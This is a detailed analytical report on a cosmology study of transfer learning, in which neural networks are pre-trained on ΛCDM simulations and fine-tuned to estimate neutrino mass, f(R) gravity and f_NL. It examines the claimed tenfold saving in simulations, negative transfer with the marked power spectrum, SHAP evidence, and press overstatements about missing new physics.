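where w₀ is the random starting value. In PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, d is the learning rate multiplied by the weight-decay setting. With PyTorch's default values of 0.001 and 0.01, each step removes one part in 100,000. Pre-training on 22,000 simulations takes 688 steps per pass, so 100 passes would halve the dummy node's weights and the maximum of 1,000 passes would reduce them to about a thousandth. Optuna chose both settings, and the real shrinkage could have been much larger or almost nothing.

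A dummy node with weights near zero gives almost the same output for every universe. If its added constant has also shrunk, that output is about 0.5, the best guess for a network that has not yet learned anything about neutrino mass. A new output node with random weights starts with a larger error because its guesses are off-centre or vary arbitrarily between universes.

The size of the neutrino output's weights also affects the rest of the network, because the neutrino-mass error signal that reaches the hidden layers is proportional to them. If these weights start close to zero, training has to adjust them to use the existing features before the error can change those features much. If they start at random values, the error changes the hidden layers in arbitrary directions from the first step, which may damage features that were useful for the other five parameters.

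Several studies make this account plausible. In *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) found that pre-trained features move further when the error at the start of fine-tuning is larger. According to *Optimal Representation Size* (2026), when a new output layer starts with small weights, most of the adaptation can happen in that layer, while the layers before it change little. In the closest practical example, *PEFT-MuTS*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict how long aircraft engines and industrial bearings would last, using very few examples. Starting the output layer at zero made their fine-tuning more stable, although they kept the pre-trained layers frozen and trained a small added network.

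However, Kumar and colleagues proved, for a simplified two-layer network, that fine-tuning can distort features even when the new output weights start at exactly zero, because those weights soon grow and let the training signal reach the earlier layers. Protecting the old features isn't always desirable, either. Ren and colleagues did best in some tests by training the new output layer only partway before fine-tuning everything, which left the features room to change. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, agree that the relative size of the starting weights in different layers matters, but the benefit they report comes from small weights in the earlier layers, not the last one.

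Krishnaraj and colleagues report that the design without dummy nodes fell behind when there were many fine-tuning simulations. This is also difficult to explain by the starting values of a few output weights, which one would expect to matter less as training data accumulate. Starting values can have lasting effects. Yosinski and colleagues found that the benefit of pre-training survived 450,000 further training steps, but that benefit came from whole layers of learned features, not a handful of unused weights.

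The choice of settings could be responsible instead. If Optuna ran separately for each design, it may have found better settings for the dummy-node networks. Taking the median of the ten best networks reduces the effect of luck within one search, but all ten come from that search, so luck could still affect them all.

A small experiment could settle much of this. The team could add the neutrino output after pre-training, as in the design without dummy nodes, but start its weights at zero and use the same hidden layers and settings for both designs. If the gap disappeared, dummy nodes would just be an indirect way of starting the new output with small weights. Repeating Optuna's search several times for each design would show how much of the gap comes from the search. Neither experiment would need new simulations.

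## How the saving in simulations was measured

The saving of almost a factor of ten is in the number of extended-model simulations, not in running time. Once trained, a network turns a power spectrum into estimates almost instantly, with or without pre-training.

Some news reports changed what the count measured. Kurbanova's *На краю известного* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, describes transfer learning as making the analysis of complex processes ten times faster. Tech Times' *Transfer Learning Slashes Cosmology AI Costs* (2026) reports that simulation costs can drop by a factor of ten, which is closer but does not count the ΛCDM simulations.

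Simulations use nearly all of the computing time in this kind of work. In *How many simulations do we need for simulation-based inference in cosmology?* (2025), Bairagi, Wandelt and Villaescusa-Navarro trained a larger network of the same type on 2,000 power spectra in about an hour on one graphics processor. At that rate, trying 100 combinations of settings would take about 100 hours on the same processor. Simulating 1,000 ΛCDM universes, at roughly 330 CPU-hours each, takes about 330,000 CPU-hours.

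### Reading the learning curves

Krishnaraj and colleagues plotted the test error against the number of extended-model simulations used in training, with one curve for networks trained from scratch and others for fine-tuned networks. The error generally falls as the number of simulations grows.

The saving is the horizontal distance between two curves. For a chosen error E, it is

S(E) = N_scratch(E) / N_fine-tuned(E)

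where each N is the number of extended-model simulations that kind of network needs to reach E. If training from scratch takes 1,000 simulations and fine-tuning takes 100, S is 10.

The saving, S, depends on the error chosen, so a single value describes only part of the plot. The smallest training set that Krishnaraj and colleagues mention has 50 simulations, and the full neutrino training set has 1,400. If 50 is the smallest they used, a tenfold saving can only appear where training from scratch requires at least 500 simulations.

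If pre-training makes a network only modestly more accurate, that network can still match one trained from scratch on several times as many simulations, because accuracy improves slowly as simulations are added. Bairagi and colleagues measured this improvement for a network learning the five ΛCDM parameters from scratch. They used a logarithmic measure of error, and its distance from the theoretical best shrank roughly as N^(−0.36), where N is the number of training simulations. At that rate, halving the distance takes about seven times as many simulations.

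This helps to reconcile two of the study's findings. In the main text, Krishnaraj and colleagues report that fine-tuning needed almost ten times fewer simulations in the neutrino case. In the appendix, they describe the improvement for the same case as modest and limited to some of the ΛCDM parameters and very small training sets.

Shallow curves also make the saving hard to measure precisely, since a small error in a curve's height can move the crossing point a long way sideways. The bars around each median run from the 16th to the 84th percentile of the ten best networks, so they show how much those networks differ. They may not show how much the result depends on which simulations were in the training set, which could matter a good deal when there are only 50. Krishnaraj and colleagues don't describe repeating the training with a different selection.

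The scale of the error needs some care too. With the ordinary power spectrum, the axis for total error in the neutrino case runs from 0.14 to 0.26. That is well above the 0.083 from always guessing the middle of a parameter's range, yet the networks were not doing two or three times worse than guessing. The total appears to be the sum of the parameters' errors, not their average. Rescaling and adding up the axes for the six separate parameters gives a range of 0.13 to 0.27, which fits. Guessing the middle every time would give a total of about 0.45. (This is a little less than 6/12 because Ωb varies less in the neutrino simulations than in the ΛCDM set, whose range the team used for rescaling.)

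### The saving in each case

The table covers networks that used the ordinary power spectrum. The axis ranges give only a rough idea of the errors, because the study plots its results as curves without listing the values.

| Set | Largest training set | Total error from guessing the middle | Range of the total-error axis | Reported effect of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massive neutrinos | 1,400 | about 0.45 | 0.14 to 0.26 | almost ten times fewer simulations |
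| f(R) gravity | about 1,430 | about 0.55 | 0.22 to 0.34 | significant gains, no factor given |
| Equilateral f_NL | 700 | about 0.42 | 0.10 to 0.18 | lower error, no factor given |
| Local f_NL | 700 | about 0.08 | 0.005 to 0.025 | none |

For the two f_NL sets, the guessing column assumes that the network gets the fixed parameters right.

Krishnaraj and colleagues quantify the saving only for the neutrino case and describe the f(R) result as similar. They also found a clear improvement for equilateral f_NL, which they attribute to the fact that its effects on the power spectrum are fairly easy to distinguish from those of most ΛCDM parameters.

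For local f_NL, the errors were nearly identical with and without pre-training. Pre-training didn't help because only f_NL varies in the local f_NL simulations, and the ΛCDM simulations contain no examples of how f_NL changes the power spectrum.

Krishnaraj and colleagues describe the saving as "almost an order of magnitude" in their results and "up to an order of magnitude" in their conclusion, while the press release of June 2026 gives "more than a factor of ten". The 2025 text supports only the more cautious versions. The difference between a factor of nine and a factor of eleven matters little because the crossing points are so uncertain, but omitting "up to" presents the best result from one set of simulations as typical.

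The team also varied the number of ΛCDM simulations used for pre-training, from 2,000 to 22,000. Even 2,000 helped somewhat, and 22,000 helped more. Krishnaraj and colleagues say this is true of all their examples, though it can't be true of local f_NL.

Bairagi and colleagues' results suggest why so few simulations were enough. In their test, a network learning the ΛCDM parameters from the power spectrum needed about 4,000 simulations to extract nearly all the available information, and improved little beyond that. The test used universes with typical parameter values and included somewhat smaller scales than the transfer study did. If pre-training follows the same pattern, much of its benefit should come well before 22,000 simulations. Bairagi and colleagues also found that 1,500 simulations were too few for five parameters. The neutrino networks trained from scratch had at most 1,400 for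 six, which may be why there was room for improvement.

### What the count leaves out

The count includes only the extended-model simulations used for training. It excludes the ΛCDM simulations, which Bairagi and colleagues had created earlier to find out how many simulations a network needs, and had released publicly. The Quijote documentation lists data saved at 11 stages of cosmic history for each run, including power spectra and catalogues of collapsed clumps, so other researchers can pre-train networks on several kinds of data without running new simulations.

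The extended-model simulations also existed already. Quijote released the neutrino set in June 2022, the f(R) set in January 2024 and both f_NL sets in July 2024. The study therefore withheld some of the available simulations to find out how many a future project could do without, rather than saving any runs itself.

That future project is the main reason for the work. Bayer told Gizmodo, in *AI Learned How the Universe Works* (2026), that he was looking for methods that learn efficiently "without requiring huge new simulation suites for every scenario". Whether pre-training achieves this depends on who pays for the ΛCDM runs. If a project has to produce its own, pre-training saves computing time only when

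N_pre × c_ΛCDM < (N_scratch − N_fine-tuned) × c_ext

where N_pre is the number of pre-training simulations and each c is the computing time for one run. Take the example of 1,000 simulations reduced to 100, a saving of 900. Pre-training on 2,000 purpose-made ΛCDM runs would pay off if each extended run took more than 2.2 times as long as a ΛCDM run. With 22,000, the ratio would have to exceed 24.

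Estimates of how much longer an extended run takes than a ΛCDM run vary widely. The rough comparison of published figures for f(R) gravity gave a ratio of about 1.5. *Fast full N-body simulations of generic modified gravity* (2021) gives a range from 2 to around 10 for modified-gravity programs in general. For a project studying only one extension with the slower programs, a new set of 2,000 ΛCDM runs might therefore save more computing time than it takes, but a new set of 22,000 would not. If the set of 22,000 is reused and each extended run takes ten times as long as a ΛCDM run, the set saves time overall by the third extension. At a ratio of 2, this takes 13 extensions. Both figures assume a tenfold saving for every extension, which the study found in just one case.

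Counting processor-hours for both stages would give a fuller account of the saving. Yamamoto and Bayer (2026) later did this with *FastPM* and found that one pre-training set took more computing than training from scratch.

The count also excludes the 300 validation simulations that every neutrino network used. With them included, the reduction is from 1,300 simulations to 400 instead of from 1,000 to 100, and the saving falls from a factor of 10 to about 3. A project with few simulations would probably use a smaller validation set, which would restore some of the saving but make the choice of when to stop training less reliable. The study doesn't show how well fine-tuning works when validation data are also scarce.

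### Which parameters improved

Adding up the errors of six parameters can hide what happens to each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pre-training reduces the error in four parameters from 0.04 to 0.02 each but raises the error in the other two from 0.010 to 0.012 each. The average error falls by more than 40%, from 0.030 to 0.017, even though the error in two parameters rises by 20%. Pre-training would then make the results worse for a researcher who wants to measure those two.

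Pre-training helped some parameters more than others, as the study's separate plots for each parameter show. In the neutrino case, using the ordinary power spectrum, it gave little or no benefit for σ8 or Mν, even with very few simulations. In the f(R) case, the errors in σ8, Mν and f_R0 were nearly identical with and without pre-training. In both cases, the overall result improved mainly because the networks learned other ΛCDM parameters from fewer simulations. In the equilateral f_NL case, every parameter improved except σ8 and Ωb, and Ωb was fixed in those simulations.

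The axes of the neutrino plots roughly show which parameters the total error depends on most. After rescaling, ns, h and Ωb account for about 70% of the difference between the highest and lowest total errors, and σ8 for only about 7%. Even at the top of its axis, σ8 contributes about 0.011 to a total of roughly 0.26, so doubling its error there would raise the total by only about 4%.

This reduces the practical value of the saving. Astronomers already know ns and h far better than these networks can estimate them. The lowest errors on the axes correspond to typical errors of about 0.045 in ns and 0.07 in h, while Omori and colleagues measured them to within 0.003 and 0.004. Someone looking for new physics could use those measurements instead of having the network estimate the two parameters from a power spectrum.

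The results differ for the new-physics parameters. The next table compares the range of errors shown on the axes of their plots, again for the ordinary power spectrum, with the error from always guessing the middle of the parameter's range. Errors are in the squared units of each parameter.

| Set | Parameter | Error from guessing the middle | Range of the plot's axis | Effect of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
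| Massive neutrinos | Mν | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.085 | little or none |
| f(R) gravity | Mν | 0.082 | 0.070 to 0.090 | almost none |
| f(R) gravity | f_R0 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.5 to 8.5 × 10⁻⁹ | almost none |
| Equilateral f_NL | f_NL | 120,000 | 90,000 to 130,000 | some improvement |
| Local f_NL | f_NL | 30,000 | 1,500 to 4,500 | none |

In the first four rows, the axis extends only a little below the error from guessing. For neutrino mass, the bottom of the axis corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25 eV, compared with 0.29 eV for a network that ignores the data. These networks learned little about the new physics, whether or not they had been pre-trained. Local f_NL is the exception, with typical errors of roughly 40 to 70, compared with 173 for guessing. Nothing else varies in those simulations, so any systematic change in the power spectrum comes from f_NL.

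The lack of benefit for Mν and f_R0 is therefore weak evidence about transfer learning itself. If the power spectrum contains too little information to separate neutrino mass from the other parameters, no training method can recover it, and the two curves will lie close together. The tenfold saving does show that pre-training helps a network learn some of the ΛCDM parameters in universes that also contain massive neutrinos. This is useful because neutrinos alter the power spectrum, so a network trained only on ΛCDM could infer the wrong parameters from it. But it does not show that neutrino mass can be measured with a tenth of the simulations.

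The marked power spectrum is a better test because it contains much more information about neutrino mass. With it, pre-training still reduced the total error, but it made the estimates of σ8 and Mν worse when extended-model simulations were scarce.

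## Why pre-training made neutrino mass harder to measure

With dummy nodes, pre-training made the estimates of σ8 and neutrino mass worse only when the networks used the marked power spectrum. According to Krishnaraj and colleagues, a network trained on ΛCDM learns to treat certain features of the data as signs of σ8, and then has to unlearn this when neutrinos can cause the same features. This explanation fits the errors well, but the evidence that unlearning took place inside the network is weaker.

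### What counts as negative transfer

The earliest study of negative transfer in machine learning dates from 2005, according to Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*. For years afterwards, researchers described it only loosely, as earlier learning that harms later performance. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, gave it an exact definition. Let A be a training procedure, S the data for the original task, T the data for the new task, and R the expected error on the new task. Negative transfer occurs when

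R(A(S, T)) > R(A(∅, T))

where ∅ means that the procedure gets no data from the original task. The left side minus the right side is the negative transfer gap. In the neutrino case, S is the set of ΛCDM simulations, T is the set of neutrino simulations used for training, and the error on the neutrino test universes estimates R.

Procedure A has to be the same for the fine-tuned networks and those trained from scratch, or a difference in settings could be mistaken for an effect of the data. The study mostly meets this condition, although it's unclear whether both groups had the same limits on their learning rate. The gap also depends on which error R measures, and can be positive for σ8 but negative for the total error.

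If the gap is close to zero, pre-training was useless but did no harm, as with local f_NL. Forgetting is a different problem. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) defines catastrophic forgetting as a network's tendency to lose knowledge of earlier tasks while it learns new ones. To measure it here, the team would have had to give the fine-tuned networks ΛCDM universes again and check whether their estimates had become worse. The study had no need for this test, because its goal was accuracy on the extended models. (Usage varies between fields. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers who train networks on a series of tasks sometimes count forgetting as negative transfer too.)

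Steps that prevent forgetting can make negative transfer worse. *Transferability in Deep Learning* describes combining a small learning rate with early stopping as perhaps the simplest way to avoid forgetting. Krishnaraj and colleagues used early stopping and lower learning rates in fine-tuning, which can also preserve patterns learned in pre-training that no longer hold.

Wang and colleagues attribute negative transfer to differences between the data for the two tasks. The most important difference here is that the same power spectrum can correspond to different parameters in each task, since heavy neutrinos can produce a spectrum that would imply a low σ8 in ΛCDM.

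### How σ8 and neutrino mass imitate each other

For the power spectrum, a degeneracy between σ8 and neutrino mass means that

∂P(k)/∂Mν ≈ c × ∂P(k)/∂σ8

at every wavenumber k, with the same constant c throughout. An analyst could then raise one parameter, adjust the other to compensate, and get almost the same curve. If the match is close but not exact, the information lies in the small remaining difference, which random variation between universes can hide. Several parameters can also combine to imitate another one, and Krishnaraj and colleagues suspect that Ωm takes part in this degeneracy as well.

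In *Detecting Neutrino Mass by Combining Matter Clustering, Halos, and Voids*, Bayer, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2021) used Quijote simulations and the same 79 wavenumbers as the transfer study to calculate the smallest error in neutrino mass that an ideal analysis of one simulated cube could achieve with all six parameters unknown. The power spectrum alone gave an error of 0.77 eV, and counts of massive clumps of matter alone gave 1.6 eV. Using both together reduced the error to 0.061 eV, and adding counts of voids reduced it to 0.018 eV. Each measurement alone allows a long line of combinations of σ8 and neutrino mass, but the lines run in different directions, so few combinations fit all the measurements.

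An error of 0.77 eV also explains why the networks using the ordinary power spectrum hardly improved on guessing. The simulated neutrino masses have a standard deviation of only 0.29 eV, so a measurement that imprecise adds little to what a network can learn from the range of masses in its training set.

Degeneracies with neutrino mass can also affect claims of new physics based on real data. In *Revisiting observational constraints on coupled exponential quintessence with energy and momentum transfers*, Beltrán Jiménez, Ichiki and colleagues (2026) examined models in which dark energy and dark matter exchange energy and momentum. Some combinations of observations favoured an exchange of momentum, which slows the growth of clumps. The evidence disappeared when the team let neutrino mass vary, because neutrino mass was degenerate with the exchange of energy.

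### A power spectrum that gives more weight to voids

The marked power spectrum separates σ8 and neutrino mass much better. To compute it, one multiplies the density at each point by a weight, called a mark, and then takes the power spectrum of the result. Massara, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2020), in *Using the Marked Power Spectrum to Detect the Signature of Neutrinos*, used the mark

m(x) = [(1 + δs) / (1 + δs + δ_R(x))]ᵖ

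Here δ_R(x) is the fractional departure from average density within a sphere of radius R around the point x. The exponent p sets how strongly the weight depends on density, and δs softens that dependence. If p is positive, emptier places get more weight. The team tried 125 combinations of settings. Among those with R of at least 10 megaparsecs divided by h, the combination R = 10, p = 2 and δs = 0.25 gave the best precision on neutrino mass. Krishnaraj and colleagues cite this work for their marked power spectrum but do not list their own settings.

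With these values, a region of average density has a weight of 1. A void with 30% of the average density has a weight of about 5.2, and a region with three times the average density has a weight of about 0.15. Multiplying density by weight gives 1.5 for the void and 0.44 for the dense region, so the void now contributes more.

Voids are useful because neutrinos are spread more evenly than dark matter. If a void has 30% of the usual dark matter but nearly the usual number of neutrinos, neutrinos make up roughly three times their normal share of its matter. The ordinary power spectrum depends heavily on the most massive clumps, where neutrinos' share is smallest.

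The marked spectrum also captures information that the ordinary power spectrum misses. The weight at each point depends on the density around it, so the marked spectrum is sensitive to how waves of different lengths line up. Philcox, Massara and Spergel (2020), in *What does the Marked Power Spectrum Measure?*, found that the mark carries information from small-scale structure into the large-scale part of the spectrum. Massara and colleagues add that its values at different wavenumbers fluctuate more independently than those of the ordinary power spectrum, so the small scales provide more new information.

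The next table gives the errors that Massara and colleagues forecast for an ideal analysis of one cube.

| Summary | Matter included | Error in Mν | Error in σ8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary power spectrum | all matter | 0.83 eV | 0.013 |
| Marked power spectrum | all matter | 0.017 eV | 0.0019 |
| Ordinary power spectrum | all except neutrinos | 1.4 eV | 0.080 |
| Marked power spectrum | all except neutrinos | 0.50 eV | 0.030 |

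The marked power spectrum reduces the error in neutrino mass almost fiftyfold when it includes all matter, but less than threefold when it excludes neutrinos. The second case is closer to what astronomers can observe, because galaxies trace the dark and ordinary matter.

*Beware of Fake νs* (Bayer, Banerjee and Seljak, 2021) compared two simulated universes, one with a neutrino mass of 0.15 eV and one with massless neutrinos and starting ripples adjusted to imitate the effect of the mass. The two universes had almost identical marked power spectra for dark and ordinary matter, but the spectra for all matter, neutrinos included, differed on every scale. Most of the extra information about neutrino mass therefore lies in the three-dimensional distribution of all matter, which current surveys can't map.

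The transfer study found negative transfer in data on all matter, and astronomers can't collect such data. Krishnaraj and colleagues expect pre-training to work better with galaxy maps or measurements of bent light, because these are less sensitive to neutrino mass. That may be right, but these maps and measurements would also contain less information about neutrino mass.

On the study's plot, the networks' lowest marked error for neutrino mass corresponds to a typical error of about 0.17 eV, ten times the forecast of 0.017 eV. The forecast is for an ideal analysis of universes close to one standard case, whereas the networks had to cover very wide parameter ranges with at most 1,400 examples. Their error was still clearly lower than 0.25 eV, the best the ordinary power spectrum allowed, so these networks had learned something about neutrino mass that pre-training could disrupt.

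### What happened to the errors

Krishnaraj and colleagues found that, with the marked power spectrum, pre-training reduced the accuracy of σ8 and Mν estimates most when the training sets were smallest, such as 50 neutrino simulations. Estimates of the other four parameters were equally or somewhat more accurate with pre-training.

Wang and colleagues point out that the size of the training set can affect negative transfer in two opposing ways. More data for the new task improve training from scratch, which makes pre-training more likely to fall behind, but they also help a network identify which parts of its earlier learning still apply. The second effect seems to have been stronger for neutrino mass, since the harm faded as simulations were added.

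The plots hint at the size of the loss. The axis for the squared error in σ8 is labeled up to 0.00225 for the marked power spectrum and 0.0018 for the ordinary one, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.047 and 0.042. The marked power spectrum contains more information about σ8, so one would expect smaller errors. The highest points probably belong to fine-tuned networks with very few neutrino simulations.

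Krishnaraj and colleagues report in their main text that pre-training always lowered the total error, with either kind of power spectrum. In their appendix, they report that pre-training brought no significant advantage with the marked power spectrum at any number of simulations. Both can be true if the fine-tuned networks did better by a margin too small to matter.

The separate errors also suggest a small margin. With the ordinary power spectrum, neutrino mass accounts for only about 15% of the difference between the highest and lowest total errors on the plots' axes. With the marked power spectrum, its share is nearly 40%, because the networks can now learn to estimate it. A worse estimate of neutrino mass therefore cancels more of the improvement that pre-training brings to estimates of h, ns and the share of ordinary matter. The tenfold saving in simulations applies only to the ordinary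 power spectrum.

The comparison between the two kinds of power spectrum is the study's best evidence about the cause. Both came from the same universes and went through the same training procedure, so if low learning rates or small differences in how the simulations were run had caused the harm on their own, it should have appeared with both. The f(R) results support this. Those universes also contain massive neutrinos, but the team saw no such loss there using only the ordinary power spectrum. However, they tried the marked power spectrum only on the neutrino set, so the finding of negative transfer in the dummy-node design is based on a single case.

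### A toy example

The data with more information about neutrino mass led to the worse result, which may seem odd. But pre-training can harm the estimate of neutrino mass only if σ8 and neutrino mass are partially degenerate. Their effects must look similar enough that the rule learned in pre-training gives wrong answers, but different enough that a network trained from scratch can separate them. If the two were perfectly degenerate, there would be nothing to learn about neutrino mass, so pre-training could not make the estimate worse.

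A toy example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Let s stand for σ8 and m for neutrino mass, and suppose the data contain only two signals:

d = s − 0.5m (small scales, measured precisely)

e = s (large scales, measured with noise)

In pre-training, m is always 0, so the signals d and e both equal s. Because d is more precise, the network learns to estimate s from d and ignore e.

Now take a universe with s = 0.8 and m = 0.4. The small-scale signal is d = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the pre-trained network estimates s as 0.6, which is 0.2 too low. To get both parameters right, it has to learn new rules:

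s = e

m = 2(e − d)

The new rule for m doubles the noise in e. If noise raises e from 0.80 to 0.83, the estimate of s is 0.03 too high, and the estimate of m is 2 × (0.83 − 0.60) = 0.46, which is 0.06 too high.

The negative transfer comes from where training starts. Noise alone doesn't cause it, because a network trained from scratch has to learn the same rules from equally noisy data. Pre-training strongly tuned the network to infer s from d, but did nothing to make it preserve e in its hidden layers. A network trained from scratch starts with random weights, which usually let some of both signals through.

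The rule learned in pre-training can be worse than no rule. Suppose s is spread evenly from 0.6 to 1.0 and m from 0 to 1, roughly like σ8 and neutrino mass in the simulations. Always guessing 0.8 for s gives a typical error of 0.12, while reading s from d gives 0.29. The network can quickly reduce this to 0.14 by adding 0.25 to every estimate, which corrects the average shortfall. To improve further, it must learn how the error depends on m, and with only a few examples, training may stop before that happens.

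(The toy exaggerates the problem. Even the largest σ8 errors on the plots for dummy-node networks were well below those from guessing, so fine-tuning on a few dozen simulations had already corrected much of the mistake.)

The ordinary power spectrum corresponds to a weaker effect of m on d. The table compares the original toy with one in which d = s − 0.05m.

| | d = s − 0.5m | d = s − 0.05m |
|---|---|---|
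| Error in s from the old rule when m = 0.4 | 0.2 too low | 0.02 too low |
| Correct rule for m | 2(e − d) | 20(e − d) |
| Error in m if e is 0.03 too high | 0.06 | 0.6 |

When the effect is weaker, the old rule for s remains nearly right, so pre-training does little harm. But m only runs from 0 to 1, so an estimate with an error of 0.6 is useless, and training from scratch can't avoid that error either. This matches the results for the ordinary power spectrum. The marked power spectrum is more like the original toy example, because neutrino mass clearly affects the data and the ΛCDM rule is further off.

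### Looking inside the networks with SHAP

To test whether the networks had to unlearn something, Krishnaraj and colleagues used SHAP, a method that scores how much each input contributed to a particular output. It starts from a baseline, usually the network's average estimate, and divides the difference between that baseline and the actual estimate among the inputs. A score is positive if the input raised the estimate and negative if it lowered it. In the toy example, suppose d averages 0.8 but is 0.6 in a particular universe. For the pre-trained network, d gets a score of −0.2 and e gets zero.

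The real networks take the marked power spectrum at each wavenumber as input. Krishnaraj and colleagues compared a network pre-trained on 22,000 ΛCDM simulations with one fine-tuned on 50 neutrino simulations, where the negative transfer was strongest. They plotted the scores for Ωm and σ8 in both networks, and for Mν in the fine-tuned one.

In the pre-trained network, high small-scale values strongly raised the estimate of σ8. After fine-tuning, they raised the estimate of neutrino mass (Mν) and lowered the estimate of σ8, which now relied more on large scales. The estimate of Ωm depended less on small scales than before, but its dependence on large scales changed little. The team concluded that the network's estimates got worse because it had to unlearn its small-scale rule for σ8, use those scales partly for neutrino mass, and relearn σ8 from other scales.

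The shift is what their explanation predicts, but it would probably also appear in a network that had nothing to unlearn. Change the toy slightly so that neutrino mass also has a small effect on large scales, with d = s − 0.5m and e = s − 0.1m. The correct rules become

s = 1.25e − 0.25d

m = 2.5(e − d)

The small-scale signal d counted in favour of s in pre-training, but counts against it in the new task. Any network that solves the new task correctly must count d against s, whether or not it was pre-trained. The reversal in the real network may therefore reflect the new task rather than difficulty unlearning the old one.

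SHAP scores for a network trained from scratch on the same 50 neutrino simulations could separate these explanations, but the team showed none. If that network's scores had the same pattern as the fine-tuned network's, the pattern could not explain why pre-training made the estimates worse. If the fine-tuned network's pattern instead fell between those of the pre-trained and from-scratch networks, that would be good evidence of incomplete unlearning.

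Krishnaraj and colleagues say that neutrinos suppress small-scale power, which suggests that high values should lower the estimate of Mν. But in the scores they report for neutrino mass, high values raised it. This need not be a mistake, because the marked power spectrum emphasizes voids and the simulated universes with heavy neutrinos start from stronger ripples. Either could change the direction of the effect. A plot of how the marked power spectrum changes with Mν at fixed σ8 would show whether the network had learned the right direction.

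SHAP scores are also hard to interpret when inputs rise and fall together. Suppose the spectrum always has the same value at two neighbouring wavenumbers, so x₁ = x₂. A network that uses x₁ and one that uses 3x₁ − 2x₂ would then give identical estimates, but SHAP could show x₂ having no effect in the first and a strong negative effect in the second. In the marked power spectrum, neighbouring values aren't identical, and their random fluctuations are less correlated than in the ordinary power spectrum. But changing a parameter such as σ8 changes many values at once, so they remain correlated across the simulated universes. A consistent reversal over many small-scale values is more convincing than a reversal at one, but it could still depend partly on how a particular network weighted correlated inputs. The plots show only one network of each type, and a different selection of 50 simulations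 might have given different scores.

The distinction between small and large scales is also less clear-cut here, because the mark carries small-scale information into the large-scale part of the spectrum, as Philcox and colleagues found. A network that relies more on large-scale values to estimate σ8 may still be using information about small structures.

A more direct test would check whether a pre-trained network's error in σ8 depends on neutrino mass, as it should if the network mistakes the effect of neutrinos for a change in σ8. In the toy example, the estimate of s falls further below the true value as m increases. The study reports squared errors, which don't show whether an estimate was too high or too low. Plotting the signed error in σ8 against the true neutrino mass, for fine-tuned networks and for networks trained from scratch, would show whether pre-training caused this mistake.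 The 300 neutrino universes in the test set would be enough to try it.

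## What the study shows about missing new physics, and what it did not test

Krishnaraj and colleagues trained their networks on examples of the new physics, labelled with its true strength, and then measured how accurately the networks estimated that strength in other universes. They did not test whether the networks missed anything. Many news reports nevertheless presented the worse estimates of neutrino mass as a warning that AI could overlook new physics. Headlines listed by SISSA Medialab, the journal's publisher, include the phrases "risks blind spots" and "risks missing new physics".

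### Estimating, detecting and noticing

Estimating a parameter means finding out how strong a known effect is. If a universe has a neutrino mass of 0.4 eV and the network estimates 0.3 eV, the error is 0.1 eV.

To decide whether an effect is present, an analyst sets a threshold and claims a detection if the result exceeds it. A false alarm occurs when chance pushes the result over the threshold in a universe without the effect, and a missed detection occurs when the result stays below the threshold in a universe with it. Raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed detections, so a claim that a method misses new physics means little without a false-alarm rate.

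Noticing physics that nobody specified is harder still, because there are no examples to train on and no parameter to estimate. The analyst can only check whether the standard model fits the data badly. A common measure of misfit is χ², which divides each gap between the data and the best-fitting theory by its expected scatter, then adds up the squares. With 79 independent values and five fitted parameters, χ² averages 74 and typically varies by about 12 through chance. If some new physics raised it by 9, that would be a 3σ signal in a search for that specific effect, but less than 1σ in a general check for misfit, where it would go unnoticed.

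All of the study's results concern parameter estimation. Even where pre-training did the most harm, the network had already trained on 50 universes with known neutrino masses. The headlines suggest that a network trained only on standard universes was tested on one with unfamiliar physics. The team could have run that test by giving neutrino universes to a pre-trained network before fine-tuning it, but the study reports no such test. The network's output could not have indicated a misfit, because it consists only of values for the five ΛCDM parameters and a dummy output that means nothing until fine-tuning.

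A single best estimate is also not enough to claim a detection. A network that minimises squared error learns, ideally, to output the mean of the posterior:

ŷ(d) = E[y | d]

where d is the data and y the true parameter. The mean leaves out the width of the posterior. An estimate of 0.3 eV would be strong evidence for neutrino mass if the uncertainty were 0.05 eV and almost none if it were 0.3 eV, but the study's networks would output 0.3 in both cases. The neutrino set also contains no massless universes, since its masses start at 0.01 eV, so its test universes can't show how often a network would raise a false alarm.

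### From a larger error to a missed signal

The worry in the headlines is still a reasonable one. The argument for it has four steps, and the study establishes only the first.

1. Pre-training increases the error in neutrino mass. Krishnaraj and colleagues found this with the marked power spectrum and few neutrino simulations.
2. The error also increases for light neutrinos, which are the hardest to detect. The study averages the error over masses up to 1 eV, and only about 9% of its neutrino universes have a mass below 0.1 eV, so the whole increase could come from heavier neutrinos.
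3. The larger error makes it harder to tell light neutrinos from massless ones. This is often true, but it depends on the kind of error.
4. Researchers would rely on such a network to search for neutrino mass. They would have to use it after training on only a few dozen neutrino simulations, and without comparing it with a network trained from scratch.

The third step is easiest to see with a simple model. Suppose that the estimates for universes of neutrino mass M follow a bell curve centred on M with standard deviation s, and that the analyst claims a detection when an estimate exceeds z × s. The mass with an even chance of detection is then

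M_half = z × s

At a 3σ threshold (z = 3), if pre-training raised s from 0.020 to 0.024 eV, M_half would rise from 0.060 to 0.072 eV. A mass of 0.065 eV would then usually be missed by the less accurate network but detected by the more accurate one.

Mistaking part of the neutrino signal for σ8 could do more damage than extra scatter. If the network attributes a fraction b of the signal to σ8, its estimates centre on (1 − b)M, and for the same scatter

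M_half = z × s / (1 − b)

If b is one half, the mass needed for an even chance of detection doubles. The rest of the signal appears as a shift in σ8, and because ΛCDM allows many values of σ8, the output looks normal. This is the strongest argument that AI could miss new physics. Other data might still expose the mistake. If a network returned a σ8 of 0.75 from real data, well below the measured 0.813, cosmologists would have a reason to investigate.

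A larger squared error doesn't always mean more missed signals, however. The table compares two imaginary networks that have to distinguish universes with a neutrino mass of 0.10 eV from universes with massless neutrinos. Each network's threshold is three standard deviations above its average estimate for the massless case.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Average offset | 0.10 eV too high | none |
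| Scatter | 0.02 eV | 0.05 eV |
| Mean squared error | 0.0104 eV² | 0.0025 eV² |
| Detection threshold | 0.16 eV | 0.15 eV |
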